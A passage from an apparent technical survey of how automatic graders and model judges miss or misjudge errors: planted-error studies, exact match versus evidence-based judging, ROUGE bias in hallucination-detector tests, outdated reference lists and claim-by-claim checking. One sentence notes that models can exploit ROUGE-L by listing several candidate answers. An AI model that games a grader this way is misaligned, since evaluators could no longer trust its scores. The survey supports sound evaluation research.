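There appears to be no rerun of the 2024 test with judges released in 2026, so how far its miss rates have fallen is unknown. The leading models of late 2026 can do this arithmetic without difficulty and would probably miss far fewer of the calculation errors. The closest recent tests suggest that misses are still common, though they use different errors and different forms of grading. (Gharsallah and colleagues planted errors in graded steps of severity, which tests claim-by-claim checks as well as judges.)

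In *Eval-Pair Matrix*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash as judges. They changed one fact in a set of passages and had the same three models answer questions from the altered versions. For example, they changed the reported rise in attendance at women's professional basketball games in the US from 48% to 35%. The judges then checked the answers against the original passages without being told what had changed.

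The judges missed between 9% and 22% of the planted errors, depending on which model judged and which had written the answer. Across all verdicts on answers that had adopted the false claim, they missed 17%. When an answer gave both the true and the false value, they missed a third. Models were no more lenient towards their own answers than towards those of other models. A human check of 25 apparent false alarms found that none of them was actually a false alarm.

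GPT-4-Turbo's 11% with a reference is lower than this 17%, but the tasks differed, so the gap doesn't show that judges have got worse. Selvam and Ghosh's judges had to find the relevant fact in several passages and declare an error, while GPT-4-Turbo could compare two nearly identical texts and only had to withhold one point. The result does show that strong judges can miss a false figure even when they are given the correct one.

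Better judges help less when the grading criteria don't mention the fact in question. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, planted one medical error at a time in answers to questions from three health benchmarks. Each benchmark has a rubric for every question, and a model grades the answer on each criterion separately. On all three, the most common result was the same score for the original and the altered answer. On HealthBench, one of the three, this was still true when Gemini-3.1-Pro or GLM 5.2 did the grading.

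Wrong doses and thresholds were among the errors that the rubrics detected least, although clinicians agreed that such errors could change a patient's treatment. An answer with a dangerous dose of paracetamol still meets a criterion that only requires the answer to recommend the drug. A rubric that states the correct dose works much like a reference answer. In a separate experiment, Farrow and colleagues used detailed rubrics that included specific medical facts. Removing the fact-checking criteria raised the share of tied scores for hard-to-detect errors from 3.6% to 39%.

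*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* also found that the information given to a judge mattered more than the choice of judge, across three judges whose prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17.

Asking the judge to check can help as well. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), two older open models reviewed scientific manuscripts containing 145 verified errors. They detected 12.1% of the errors under an ordinary reviewing prompt and 22.2% when told to verify the content. In *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026), eight models played a court judge who received the correct record and a lawyer's submission with a planted error. The error reached only 2.9% of 3,832 rulings, but under the ordinary prompt the models explicitly corrected it 9% of the time. When the prompt stated that they had a duty to correct errors, the rate rose to 25% overall and from 53% to 84% for Claude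 Opus 5. A model can therefore avoid an error without reporting it, but a grader has to report the error to be useful.

Checks that catch most planted errors can still miss many of a model's own mistakes. In the database study, the judge-based checks stopped 70–90% of answers with planted errors, although the system also stopped at least a third of the unaltered correct answers. The system stopped only 43.7% of the wrong answers that the model produced on its own. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* therefore recommends reporting the detection rate for real errors alongside the rate for planted ones.

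## Matching answers against a list of accepted ones

Exact match rarely passes a wrong answer, because a wrong answer rarely has the same text as an accepted one. But it also rejects many correct answers that are written differently from the accepted ones.

In a pilot study, Feng and colleagues counted how often automatic matching rejected correct answers and accepted wrong ones. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and a compressed version of Qwen3-8B gave short answers to questions from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several passages. Human annotators judged 115 of the answers correct and 26 wrong. Exact match accepted none of the 26 wrong answers but rejected 48 of the 115 correct ones, or 42%. Containment, which accepts any answer that contains a reference answer, rejected 19 correct answers and accepted 2 wrong ones. The models' accuracy on these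 141 answers was therefore 82% when judged by the annotators, 70% when scored by containment and 48% when scored by exact match.

Some of the rejected answers paraphrased a reference, but often the error was in the list. When Feng and colleagues audited the lists for 52 questions, they found 11 partly wrong and could not decide about 3 others. One question asked for a river's source and its end, but the reference gave only the end.

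### Nine graders on the same answers

The main test used 998 answers from EVOUNA, a collection of answers that five older systems, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, gave to Natural Questions and TriviaQA. Annotators looked up the facts for 400 of them and judged 272 correct, 112 wrong, and 16 either abstentions or impossible to decide. The 400 included every answer on which FactForm, the team's own grader, disagreed with any of three model judges, so Feng and colleagues weighted the results to represent the full sample.

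The table shows seven of the nine graders. Some graders give partial credit, so the false-pass and false-fail figures are average errors, not counts. The last column applies the formula for measured differences from the start of the report. It shows how large a true 40-point gap between two models would appear if the grader had the same error rates for both.

| Grader | False passes | False fails | A 40-point gap appears as |
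|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.010 | 0.821 | 7 points |
| Word overlap (F1) | 0.069 | 0.666 | 11 |
| Containment | 0.058 | 0.284 | 26 |
| BEM | 0.395 | 0.153 | 18 |
| PEDANTS | 0.318 | 0.164 | 21 |
| Binary model judge | 0.027 | 0.198 | 31 |
| FactForm | 0.073 | 0.082 | 34 |

BEM and PEDANTS are models trained to recognise when two answers are equivalent. They rejected far fewer correct answers than exact match did, but gave wrong answers an average score of more than 0.3. Simple containment preserved more of the gap than either model. Embedding similarity, another loose method, compares numerical representations of the two texts' meaning. *CLEV* (2025) reports that its false-pass rate was 17.7–29.7% on HotpotQA, while the rate for exact match was 0–0.7% across all the paper's tasks.

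Exact match rejected about twice as large a share of correct answers here as in the pilot, probably because of how the answers were worded. The pilot's prompt required only a concise answer, while the EVOUNA answers include full sentences such as "The largest city in Ohio is Columbus."

The binary judge was DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which was given the reference list and marked each answer correct or incorrect. It also rejected the answer about Ohio, because the list still named Cleveland. EVOUNA's own labels are based on agreement with the references, and about 30% of the answers they mark incorrect were factually correct. A judge given only the references makes the same error when a correct answer is missing from them.

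### How FactForm works

FactForm uses the same DeepSeek model as the binary judge but adds outside evidence and leaves most of the scoring to a program:

1. **Evidence.** A model reads the question, but not the answer, and writes up to three Wikipedia search queries. A program collects about 4,000 characters of passages, which the model condenses into a short note. For 212 of the 998 questions, the passages didn't settle the matter and the judge had only the references.
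2. **Form.** The judge fills in up to five fields in a fixed order: whether the text commits to one answer, how that answer relates to the references, whether the note supports it, whether the judge's own knowledge supports it, and whether it contains a material error. The judge also estimates the probability h that a careful fact-checker would accept the answer.
3. **Score table.** A program turns the fields into a score. A reference match gets 1, whatever the note says. For other answers the note decides, with 1 for support and 0 for contradiction. If the note is silent, an answer that is right but less precise than the references gets 0.85, and one that gives only some of the requested items gets 0.6. An answer that differs from the references gets 0.75, 0.5 or 0, depending on whether the judge believes it is correct, is unsure or believes it is wrong. Several candidates without a choice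 between them get 0.25, and no real answer gets 0.
4. **Penalty.** If there is a material error, the program multiplies the score by 0.25, even for a reference match.
5. **Final score.** With B for the result so far, the final score is 0.9 × B + 0.1 × h.

The answer "Columbus" scores 1 because the note supports it, even though the reference is "Cleveland". An answer that matches a reference but also contains a material error has a B of 0.25. If h is 0.2, its final score is 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.245.

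Every path through the form ends in a score because earlier judges could reply that they were unable to judge an answer. Between 79% and 89% of these answers were correct, so leaving them out would have distorted the results.

The penalty made little difference. Removing it would have raised the balanced error, the average of the false-pass and false-fail scores, only from 0.077 to 0.083. Most answers with a material error had probably scored 0 already. The note and the form mattered more. The balanced error was 0.087 without the note, and 0.092 when the judge received the same material but gave only a probability. The binary judge had a balanced error of 0.112, or 0.095 when it also received the note.

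FactForm's advantage depends on the quality of the reference list. On answers that EVOUNA marks incorrect, FactForm's balanced error was 0.156, compared with at least 0.316 for the judges that saw only references. On answers that EVOUNA marks correct, the binary judge did better, with an error of 0.192 against FactForm's 0.244. Feng and colleagues drew equal numbers of answers from both groups for almost every system and question set. An ordinary test would probably contain fewer wrongly rejected answers, so FactForm would gain less.

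The choice of judge model also matters. With GPT-6.1 Terra in place of DeepSeek, FactForm was no more accurate than the reference-based judges on the answers that all of them scored. It also costs about four times as much per answer, or a third of a cent.

Evidence can introduce new errors. One question was which number on the Beaufort scale, a measure of wind strength, corresponds to a gale. The reference answer was 8, and the answer being graded was 9. The Wikipedia note loosely described a gale as spanning both forces, so FactForm gave the wrong answer a score of 0.98.

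### How a grading error changes the choice of a confidence rule

False fails can also affect whether a system answers. Suppose a team wants a model to answer only when it is likely to be right. The model states its confidence in each answer, and the system withholds any answer whose confidence is below a threshold. Stated confidence is often too high or too low, so the team compares rules for adjusting it and keeps the one with the lowest Brier score. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the adjusted confidence and the result, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

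In one case from the pilot, the model gave a correct answer that didn't match the wording of the reference. Its stated confidence was 1.00, and one adjustment rule lowered this to 0.72. These are the squared differences:

| Label | Stated confidence, 1.00 | Adjusted confidence, 0.72 |
|---|---|---|
| Human: correct (1) | 0 | 0.078 |
| Exact match: wrong (0) | 1 | 0.518 |

Under the human label the stated confidence is better by 0.078, but under exact match the adjusted one is better by 0.482. The grading error has moved the comparison by 0.56. Feng and colleagues derive this shift directly from the difference between the rules and the size of the error:

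shift = −2 × (adjusted − stated confidence) × (grader's score − true label)

= −2 × (0.72 − 1.00) × (0 − 1) = −0.56.

A negative shift favours the adjusted rule. The shift for a whole test is the average over all answers, and errors don't affect it when both rules give the same confidence in an answer. Random errors in both directions could partly cancel out. But in the pilot, every exact-match error was a false fail, so each one favoured whichever rule was less confident in that answer.

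Over the 141 answers, the rules selected using exact match appeared to beat the stated confidence by 0.239 Brier points, but under human labels they were worse by 0.103. Because of the faulty grading, a system using these rules with a threshold of 0.8 would have accepted 57.4 fewer correct answers per 100 and only 7.8 fewer wrong ones.

A repeat with 255 new questions gave a much smaller loss of 0.017, which is compatible with no loss. The pilot shows that grading errors can reverse such a choice, but not how often they do.

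### ROUGE and the hallucination detectors

A model that answers in sentences loses more of its correct answers to false fails than one that answers in single words, which makes rankings of models less reliable. Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, showed how large this effect can be with ROUGE-L, a word-overlap score originally developed for summaries. ROUGE-L calculates F1 from the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts. Following earlier studies, Janiak and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it scored at least 0.3.

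One of their examples asks when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, with "1813" as the reference. The model's answer was a 12-word sentence that named Jane Austen and gave the year 1813. Its precision is 1/12 and its recall is 1, so

F1 = 2 × (1/12) × 1 / (1/12 + 1) = 0.15,

and the correct answer fails. Another question asks how many episodes a television season had. The reference is "24 episodes" and the answer is "23 episodes". Precision and recall are both 1/2, so F1 is 0.5 and the wrong answer passes. With a one-word reference, a correct answer of n words scores 2 / (n + 1), which falls below 0.3 at six words. "The capital of Tanzania is Dodoma" has six words and would fail if the reference were just "Dodoma".

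Janiak and colleagues graded two small models on Natural Questions with both ROUGE-L and a model judge, GPT-4o-mini, which saw the references. These are the resulting accuracies, with and without sample answers in the prompt:

| Model and prompt | ROUGE-L | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, no samples | 24.2% | 43.2% |
| Mistral-7B, no samples | 7.8% | 39.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, with samples | 28.1% | 29.2% |
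| Mistral-7B, with samples | 20.9% | 35.8% |

Without sample answers, Llama's ROUGE-L score is three times Mistral's, but its judged accuracy is only slightly higher. Adding short sample answers raises both models' ROUGE-L scores but lowers their judged accuracy. A team relying on ROUGE-L would have mistaken a change in format for an improvement in knowledge.

The study's main subject was hallucination detectors, methods that flag answers likely to be wrong. To test a detector, researchers need to know which answers really are wrong, and many had used ROUGE to decide. The usual measure, AUROC, is the probability that the detector rates a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random correct one, so 0.5 is chance. These are results for Mistral-7B on Natural Questions, without sample answers:

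| Detector | Labels from ROUGE-L | Labels from the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (how improbable the model found its own words) | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy (how much repeated answers differ in meaning) | 0.836 | 0.729 |
| Eigenscore (how much the model's internal states differ between answers) | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Length of the answer | 0.934 | 0.634 |

With ROUGE-L labels, answer length beat all three of the more elaborate methods. ROUGE-L marks long answers as wrong, so any detector that flags long answers will appear to work. The study's summary gives the fall in perplexity's score as "45.9%", calculated relative to the lower score. The fall is 31% of the original score and about three quarters of perplexity's advantage over chance. Not every detector did worse, and perplexity's score for Llama on TriviaQA rose from 0.733 to 0.789.

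The judge's labels are sometimes wrong too. In a human check of 200 answers, 74% of those the judge had marked wrong were wrong, compared with 40% for ROUGE-L. Janiak and colleagues say they picked answers on which the two graders disagreed, but each grader caught 95.7% of the wrong answers, which would be impossible if they had disagreed every time. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of either grader's error rate on ordinary answers.

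*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) explains why the choice of grader can change the ranking of detectors. Grading errors unrelated to a detector's scores add noise without favouring any detector. If both the errors and the scores depend on answer length, the result is biased, and a larger test won't correct the bias.

Santilli and colleagues also had four annotators label each of 450 answers. Their agreement with ROUGE-L, measured by Cohen's kappa, was about 0.46 with a pass mark of 0.1, 0.2 at 0.3, and zero at 0.5. A model judge reached 0.80–0.85, about the same as the annotators' agreement with one another. A version of ROUGE-L that requires every word of the reference but ignores extra words reached 0.71–0.75.

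### Outdated lists

A reference answer can be right when researchers publish it and wrong a few years later. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, searched the web in July 2025 for current answers to questions whose answers can change. They found that 24% of the reference answers to such questions were out of date in Natural Questions and 37% in TriviaQA. But such questions make up only 10% of Natural Questions and 2% of TriviaQA, so outdated answers affect about 2.5% and 0.8% of the full sets. These shares may be too high, since a manual check found that about a tenth of the search results were wrong.

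Outdated reference answers penalise models with more recent knowledge. On 24% of the Natural Questions items whose answers can change over time, GPT-4o-mini gave a current answer that the list rejected, compared with 9.5% for Llama-3.2-3B. This lowers GPT-4o-mini's score on the full set by about 2.5 points and the smaller model's by about 1 point. The list therefore understates the gap between them by roughly 1.5 points, and by more if it also accepts outdated answers from the smaller model.

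A model judge may detect an outdated reference, but Lee and colleagues' tests with swapped references suggest that it won't do so predictably.

An up-to-date list can expose outdated answers. *AusClinBench* (2026) grades answers about Australian clinical rules against a fixed key, without a model judge. Of 153 wrong answers that could be classified, 66% gave a rule that Australia had since replaced, 22% gave another country's rule and 12% gave a value that no rule contains. An old key would have accepted many of the outdated answers. The *AusClinBench* key also needed correcting, because one reversed label had caused six correct answers to be marked wrong.

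### Wrong answers that contain the accepted phrase

*A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (2026) reports exact match, but its small models rarely produce only the short answer, so it relies mainly on containment, which checks whether the output includes an accepted answer. It counts only whole-word matches, since a plain text search would find "Oman" inside "Romania".

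Some versions also accept the reverse, an answer that forms part of a reference. *Beyond Math and Code* (2026) regraded the same answers from a 3-billion-parameter model on 35,821 questions without this reverse rule, and the gap between two training methods grew from 5.38 to 6.31 points.

Whole-word matching still passes an answer that mentions the reference answer only to reject it. *Not One Belief* (2026), which scores mainly by checking whether a reply contains the reference, therefore had a language model read one model's long answers in full. A model can also pass by naming several candidates, and Santilli and colleagues warn that models can exploit ROUGE-L in this way if it ignores extra words. *Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham and Tran, 2026) uses a stricter procedure. If a reply is longer than four words or contains a list, a separate extractor first pulls out the answer without seeing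 the reference. The extracted answer must then match the reference or one of its listed aliases.

An answer can also give the right phrase and add something false. Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues (2026), in *How Correct Is Your Answer?*, put such answers in a separate class, below answers that are merely incomplete. ROUGE-L scored a correct answer with a true addition above one with a false addition only 27.7% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Their proposed measure, which turns the question and each answer into a statement and tests whether the statements imply each other, did so 69.5% of the time.

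These answers were rare. In the sample of about 1,000 short answers per model, GPT-4o gave 6 and Qwen3-8B gave 16. When a correct answer included extra information, that information was false about 3% of the time for GPT-4o and 7% for Qwen3-8B. A list of accepted answers contains nothing to check these additions against.

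## Checking each claim against a source

A claim-by-claim check can catch the false additions that a list of accepted answers misses, because it tests everything in the answer, not just the part the question asked for. It is most useful for long answers, such as a biography or a description of a country, which usually mix true and false statements.

### A worked example

Suppose a model writes: "Tanzania is a country in East Africa, formed in 1964. Its capital is Dar es Salaam, and its highest mountain is Kilimanjaro." The check has four steps:

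1. **Split.** A language model breaks the text into claims that each state one thing. This text has four: the region, the year, the capital and the mountain.
2. **Retrieve.** A program searches a source, such as Wikipedia, for passages that bear on each claim.
3. **Test.** A model reads each claim next to its passages and decides whether they support it. They support every claim here except the one about the capital.
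4. **Count.** Three of the four claims have support, so precision is 0.75.

Recall needs a list of what a good description would contain. Say a reference text makes six claims: the three true ones above, that Dodoma is the capital, that Dar es Salaam is the largest city, and that Tanganyika and Zanzibar united to form the country. The answer covers three of the six, so recall is 0.5 and

F1 = 2 × 0.75 × 0.5 / (0.75 + 0.5) = 0.6.

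RAGAS skips the retrieval step and uses the reference text as its source.

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) introduced this form of the method in *FActScore*. They asked language models for biographies and measured the share of claims that Wikipedia supported. ChatGPT scored 58.3%. Each biography contained dozens of claims and cost about $4 to check by hand, so they also built an automatic checker.

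Retrieval brought that checker's estimate much closer to the human one. Human annotators found support for 42.5% of the claims by text-davinci-003, the model that Alpaca imitated. ChatGPT judged 82.1% of the same claims to be supported when it checked them from memory, and 47.6% when it had passages from Wikipedia. Most of its remaining errors were unsupported claims that it marked as supported.

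FActScore measures only precision, not how much an answer covers. The 7-billion-parameter versions of Alpaca and Vicuna each scored about 40%. But Alpaca made about 17 claims per biography, of which roughly 7 were supported and 10 were not, while Vicuna made about 46, of which roughly 18 were supported and 27 were not. Min and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the number of claims and the abstention rate alongside the score.

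### Errors added in five steps

Gharsallah and colleagues tested whether a claim-based score falls steadily as an answer gets worse. They took 100 questions from Natural Questions with paragraph-length answers and had a language model paraphrase each answer. A program marked the factual phrases, and a model ranked them by importance. The program kept the top 80% and divided them into four groups, each with a mix of major and minor facts. A model then falsified the groups one after another, keeping the earlier errors in each new version. Including the unaltered paraphrase, this gave five versions of each answer, or 500 texts.

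One question was who the United States won its independence from. The paraphrase correctly dates the Declaration of Independence to 4 July 1776. The second version moves it to 5 August, and the third changes the year to 1781. In the fourth, Independence Day is an "unofficial event" instead of a federal holiday. The fifth replaces British rule with Spanish rule and renames the country the "United States of the Colonies".

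Six open models judged each text on a scale from 1 to 5, with the original answer as a reference. The claim-based methods were the standard RAGAS score, which used GPT-4o-mini, and a variant in which an open model split the text and a small entailment model tested the claims. (An entailment model only decides whether one text follows from another.)

The table gives two correlations between step number and score. Pearson's correlation measures how closely the scores follow a straight line, and Kendall's tau measures how often they put two versions in the right order. A perfect method would get −1 on both, since the score should fall as errors accumulate.

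| Method | Model | Pearson | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | Gemma 3 4B | −0.63 | −0.79 |
| Judge | Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.63 | −0.72 |
| Judge | Prometheus 2 7B | −0.62 | −0.70 |
| Judge | Phi-4 14B | −0.74 | −0.81 |
| Judge | Mistral Small 3.1 24B | −0.71 | −0.76 |
| Judge | Llama 3.3 70B | −0.74 | −0.86 |
| RAGAS | GPT-4o-mini | −0.87 | −0.95 |
| Claims with entailment model | Gemma 3 12B | −0.82 | −0.96 |
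| Claims with entailment model | Llama 3.3 70B | −0.83 | −0.94 |

Every claim-based method did better than every judge. If there are no ties, a tau of −0.95 means 97.5% of the pairs are in the right order. The fairest comparison is between the two rows for Llama 3.3 70B, the only model that appears in both roles. Splitting the answer into claims improved its tau from −0.86 to −0.94. The size of the model that did the splitting hardly mattered, since Gemma 3 12B did as well as Llama 3.3 70B.

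Gharsallah and colleagues describe the variant with the entailment model as cheaper but publish no prices or running times. They cite a related result for MiniCheck, a specialised checker with 770 million parameters, which matched GPT-4's accuracy on a standard test at roughly a four-hundredth of the cost.

The design of the test favours methods that count errors. Each step falsifies more facts, and a claim-based score is the share of facts that are still correct. The average RAGAS score fell from 1 to about 0.2, close to the 20% of factual phrases that the program had not changed. But under the judges' scoring guide, any answer with "multiple factual inaccuracies" gets 2 out of 5, so a judge that followed it could give a 2 early on and then have little room to go lower.

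The steps also don't measure whether the answer to the question is right. In the Independence Day example, the first four versions all name Britain, and only the last gets the question wrong. A grader that passed the first four and failed the fifth would be judging the answers correctly, but its correlation would be lower. The results therefore support using claim-based scores to measure how much of a long answer is false, but they are weaker evidence that these scores catch a single wrong fact, such as the wrong capital.

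A language model wrote the planted errors, so Gharsallah and colleagues compared them with errors that a human expert wrote for 20 of the questions. Two evaluators saw both versions of each step, without knowing which was the machine's, and chose the one that better fitted the intended level of error. Of the 80 pairs that were not paraphrases, both evaluators accepted both versions in 32, both preferred the machine's in 6 and both preferred the expert's in 3. Their choices directly conflicted in 2. These counts fit the paper's conclusion that the machine's errors were no worse than the expert's, but the evaluators agreed little beyond chance (kappa 0.11), so their individual choices are not very informative.

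Some of the model's errors are easier to spot than they should be. In an answer about the song "Jeanie with the Light Brown Hair", the model replaced the composer Stephen Foster with Henry Bishop in the first sentence but began the second with "Foster composed the song". A judge could notice that contradiction without knowing anything about the song.

The paper came out in September 2026, but its experiments date from 2025. Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues reported the same correlations that year in *Peut-on faire confiance aux juges ?*, at a workshop in Marseille. None of the judges was a reasoning model, and stronger judges might close some of the gap.

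### Giving the judge the source

A judge can also read the source without first splitting the answer into claims. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (October 2026), by Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak of the company Hosho, measures how much reading the source helps by keeping the judge and its instructions the same and varying only the material supplied with the answer.

One example shows why the source matters. A user asked what it costs on average to add a second floor to a house. The assistant had retrieved three passages, one of which gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot, but it replied that the passages didn't allow an estimate. That reply looks like a sensible abstention on its own, and a judge that saw only the reply found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. When the judge also saw the passages, it pointed out the price range.

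In the main comparison, three language models judged whether a source document supported each of 1,100 claims that people had already labelled. Their balanced accuracy was 0.565 to 0.587 without the document, not far above chance, and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cheapest of the three, did better with the document than Claude Opus 4.8 did without it.

The judge can find nearly as many errors from a few relevant sentences as from the whole document. On a set of answers written from retrieved passages, Kumar and colleagues gave Gemini only the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the text. It found 90.8% of the marked errors, compared with 92.7% with the full source, but produced slightly more false positives. This supports the retrieval step in claim-by-claim checking, which also gives the checker a few relevant passages.

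Small entailment models are a cheap substitute for a judge only in some tasks. Kumar and colleagues tested one that linked each claim to its evidence. On answers written from retrieved passages, it found as many errors as Gemini did when given the source, with a quarter fewer false positives. On summaries, it treated paraphrases as unsupported, so it flagged 92% of the correct summaries and had a balanced accuracy of 0.522. The entailment model that did well in the five-step test came from the same family, but the correct text in that test stayed close to the reference's wording.

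### When a reference answer helps and when it harms

On questions with a single correct answer, the judge did even better with a reference than with background knowledge, with a balanced accuracy of 0.919 against 0.852. Most of the improvement came from wrongly rejecting fewer correct answers, 4% with the reference against 15% with the knowledge. The judge caught wrong answers at similar rates, 88% with the reference and 85% with the knowledge.

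News summaries gave a very different result. Gemini checked 632 sentences from 310 summaries, about half of which contained an error, and Kumar and colleagues supplied the original article, a correct summary written by a person, both or neither:

| Supplied with the summary | Errors found | Correct sentences flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93% | 80% | 0.565 |
| Reference summary | 95% | 85% | 0.552 |
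| Article | 84% | 31% | 0.769 |
| Article and reference summary | 93% | 70% | 0.618 |

The reference summary alone did not help the judge, and adding it to the article removed about three quarters of the article's benefit. Almost all of this loss came from false alarms. With both texts, the judge wrongly flagged 70% of the correct sentences, more than twice as many as with the article alone.

A reference summary is one of many acceptable summaries. Suppose an article reports a fire that injured three people and closed a motorway, and the reference mentions only the injuries. A summary that mentions the motorway is correct, but the judge calls it unsupported because the closure isn't in the reference. By contrast, when a question asks for the capital of Tanzania, an answer that differs from the reference answer, "Dodoma", is nearly always wrong.

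Kumar and colleagues suggest that the judge relied on the reference, even though it also had the article, because comparing two short texts is easier than finding the right passage in a long one. They didn't test this explanation.

The same problem would affect a RAGAS score whenever an answer contains true claims that the reference leaves out. The five-step test could not reveal this because every version was an altered copy of the reference, with no true information added. Correct free-form descriptions or summaries graded this way are likely to score lower than that test suggests.

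Kumar and colleagues wrote down 37 predictions before running the relevant experiments, divided into 83 parts that could each pass or fail. They tested 81 of these parts, and 49 failed to meet the criteria they had set, including three where the effect clearly went in the opposite direction. The result went in the predicted direction in 50 of the 81. They based the paper on cybernetics, the theory of control systems, and most of the numerical predictions they derived from it failed.

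The 32 predictions that held included those about the source on the 1,100 claims and about the harm from reference summaries. The 0.919 for single-answer questions came from an unplanned run, though two repeats gave 0.922 and 0.920. Readers can't check when the predictions were written, because they were kept in a private repository without an outside timestamp. The summary results also depend on a small model that matched the judge's complaints to the marked errors, and no person reviewed its decisions. A second model credited about 20 percentage points fewer matches both with and without the article, so the difference between those two conditions is probably more reliable than the absolute figures.

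### Wrong and missing sources

A claim-by-claim check measures whether a source supports a claim, not whether the claim is true. Min and colleagues examined 30 claims that their annotators had marked as unsupported. For seven of these, the annotators had needed to read a whole Wikipedia page, and often it didn't mention the subject of the claim, such as an actor's donations to charity. The annotators had mislabeled three claims, and Wikipedia was inconsistent about one.

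The grading instructions of *EvoTrustRAG* (2026) include separate labels for contradicted claims and claims without enough evidence, but its headline measure doesn't distinguish between them. It counts an answer as unsupported if any claim receives either label.

An irrelevant source can be worse than none. Kumar and colleagues counted 7.5 false complaints per error-free answer with the right source, 12.4 with no source, and 20.9 with a source that belonged to another question.

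Retrieval can also turn up pages that seem to support a false claim. A claim-by-claim checker usually searches with the claim itself, whereas FactForm searches with the question alone. A search for "the capital of Tanzania is Dar es Salaam" may well return a page about the years before 1974, when that was true, and a checker that overlooks the date would accept it as support.

### Errors made in splitting

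Splitting a text too finely can remove context that a claim needs. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million excluding overseas departments." One existing method splits this sentence into three claims, the first of which is only that France has a population of 64.5 million. A source that counts the overseas departments would contradict that claim, even though the original sentence is correct. Another method keeps the whole sentence as one claim, but then a wrong year would lower the answer's score as much as a wrong population.

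Liu and colleagues keep the main statement together with its conditions but score each part separately. On the ChatGPT biographies from FActScore, their scores differed from human scores by an average of 8.2 percentage points, versus 8.5 and 9.0 for the two existing methods. The gain is small, perhaps because biographies contain few such conditions.

Outright mistakes in splitting text into claims seem to be rare. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two authors checked 410 claims by hand and found that one misstated the original text and 13 made sense only in context. *VetScore* (2026), which checks answers to veterinary questions, reports problems in 11 of 120 passages. Correcting them changed the scores of the affected passages by 0.07 on average, but changed the average score across all 120 by only 0.006.

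Even so, splitting can make a check worse when the text is short. Liu and colleagues used a collection of short but complex claims that came with their evidence. Their larger checker, Qwen3.5-397B, got an F1 of 86.2 when it tested each claim whole and between 81.1 and 85.9 with the three ways of splitting. With a smaller model from the same family, the gap was wider, at 87.6 against 81.5 to 83.5. (This test left out the search for evidence, where shorter claims might help.)

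The main reason was over-strictness, since one rejected part was enough to reject the whole claim. Wrong rejections accumulate in long answers. If a checker wrongly rejects 3% of true claims, and its errors are independent, it will reject at least one claim in about 26% of answers that make ten claims, all of them true (1 − 0.97¹⁰). Incomplete splitting can cause the opposite error. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes statements with several parts that were never split, which the checker accepted on evidence for only some of the parts.

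### One serious error among many true claims

An answer can contain only true claims and still fail to answer the question. Min and colleagues give a short biography of Mary I of England that correctly describes her exclusion from the line of succession but never explains how she became queen. Its precision is high, and only a measure of recall would reveal the omission.

A false answer to the main question can also have little effect on the average across claims. In *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write a one-paragraph answer to each of 3,000 questions with a single correct answer, then change only the most important fact in each paragraph. For a question about which tribe Geronimo was a chief of, the altered answer called him a leader of the Sioux instead of the Apache.

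The average FActScore fell only from 82.6% to 76.6%, which is about the drop we should expect. The paragraphs contained around 22 claims each, so one false claim lowers the score by 1/22, or 4.5 percentage points, and a changed fact sometimes affects more than one claim. The unaltered answers had already lost 17 points for other reasons, so a 6-point drop would be hard to notice in any single answer.

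Averaging over claims can rank an answer that gets the user's question wrong above one that gets it right. For example, two descriptions of Tanzania might each make 22 claims in reply to a user who asked for the capital. The first wrongly names Dar es Salaam but is otherwise correct, so its precision is 21/22, or 95%. The second correctly names Dodoma but gets the country's area, the depth of a lake and the date of an election wrong, so its precision is 19/22, or 86%.

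Wanner and colleagues tried to correct this by having GPT-4o label the claims that were vital to the question, usually four or five per answer. Precision on these claims alone fell from 72.8% to 48.7% when the key fact was false. A stricter rule flagged any answer with an unsupported vital claim. It caught 89.5% of the altered answers but also flagged 45% of the unaltered ones, some of which may have contained real errors.

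Neither rule can detect a missing answer. When GPT-4o deleted the key fact instead of changing it, precision on the vital claims stayed at 72.2%, and the stricter rule flagged slightly fewer answers than before. Recall on the vital points of a reference list did reveal the omission, because it fell from 52.4% to 27.5%. When a question has one correct answer, it is simpler to compare the model's answer with a reference first and then check the rest of the text claim by claim.

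## Everyday sums and travel times: grading the result and grading the steps

A grader can also check a calculation in two parts, first the result and then the steps. The journey that starts at 9:40 has a first leg of 2 h 45 min, a wait of 35 min and a second leg of 1 h 50 min, so the traveller arrives at 14:50. The table shows four possible model answers. In each one, the model adds the wait to the first leg, adds the second leg, works out the arrival time and states it in a final sentence.

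| Answer | First leg and wait | With second leg | Arrival worked out | Arrival stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Correct | 3 h 20 min | 5 h 10 min | 14:50 | 14:50 |
| B. Carrying error | 3 h 00 min | 4 h 50 min | 14:30 | 14:30 |
| C. Two errors that cancel | 3 h 30 min | 5 h 10 min | 14:50 | 14:50 |
| D. Final time miscopied | 3 h 20 min | 5 h 10 min | 14:50 | 15:40 |

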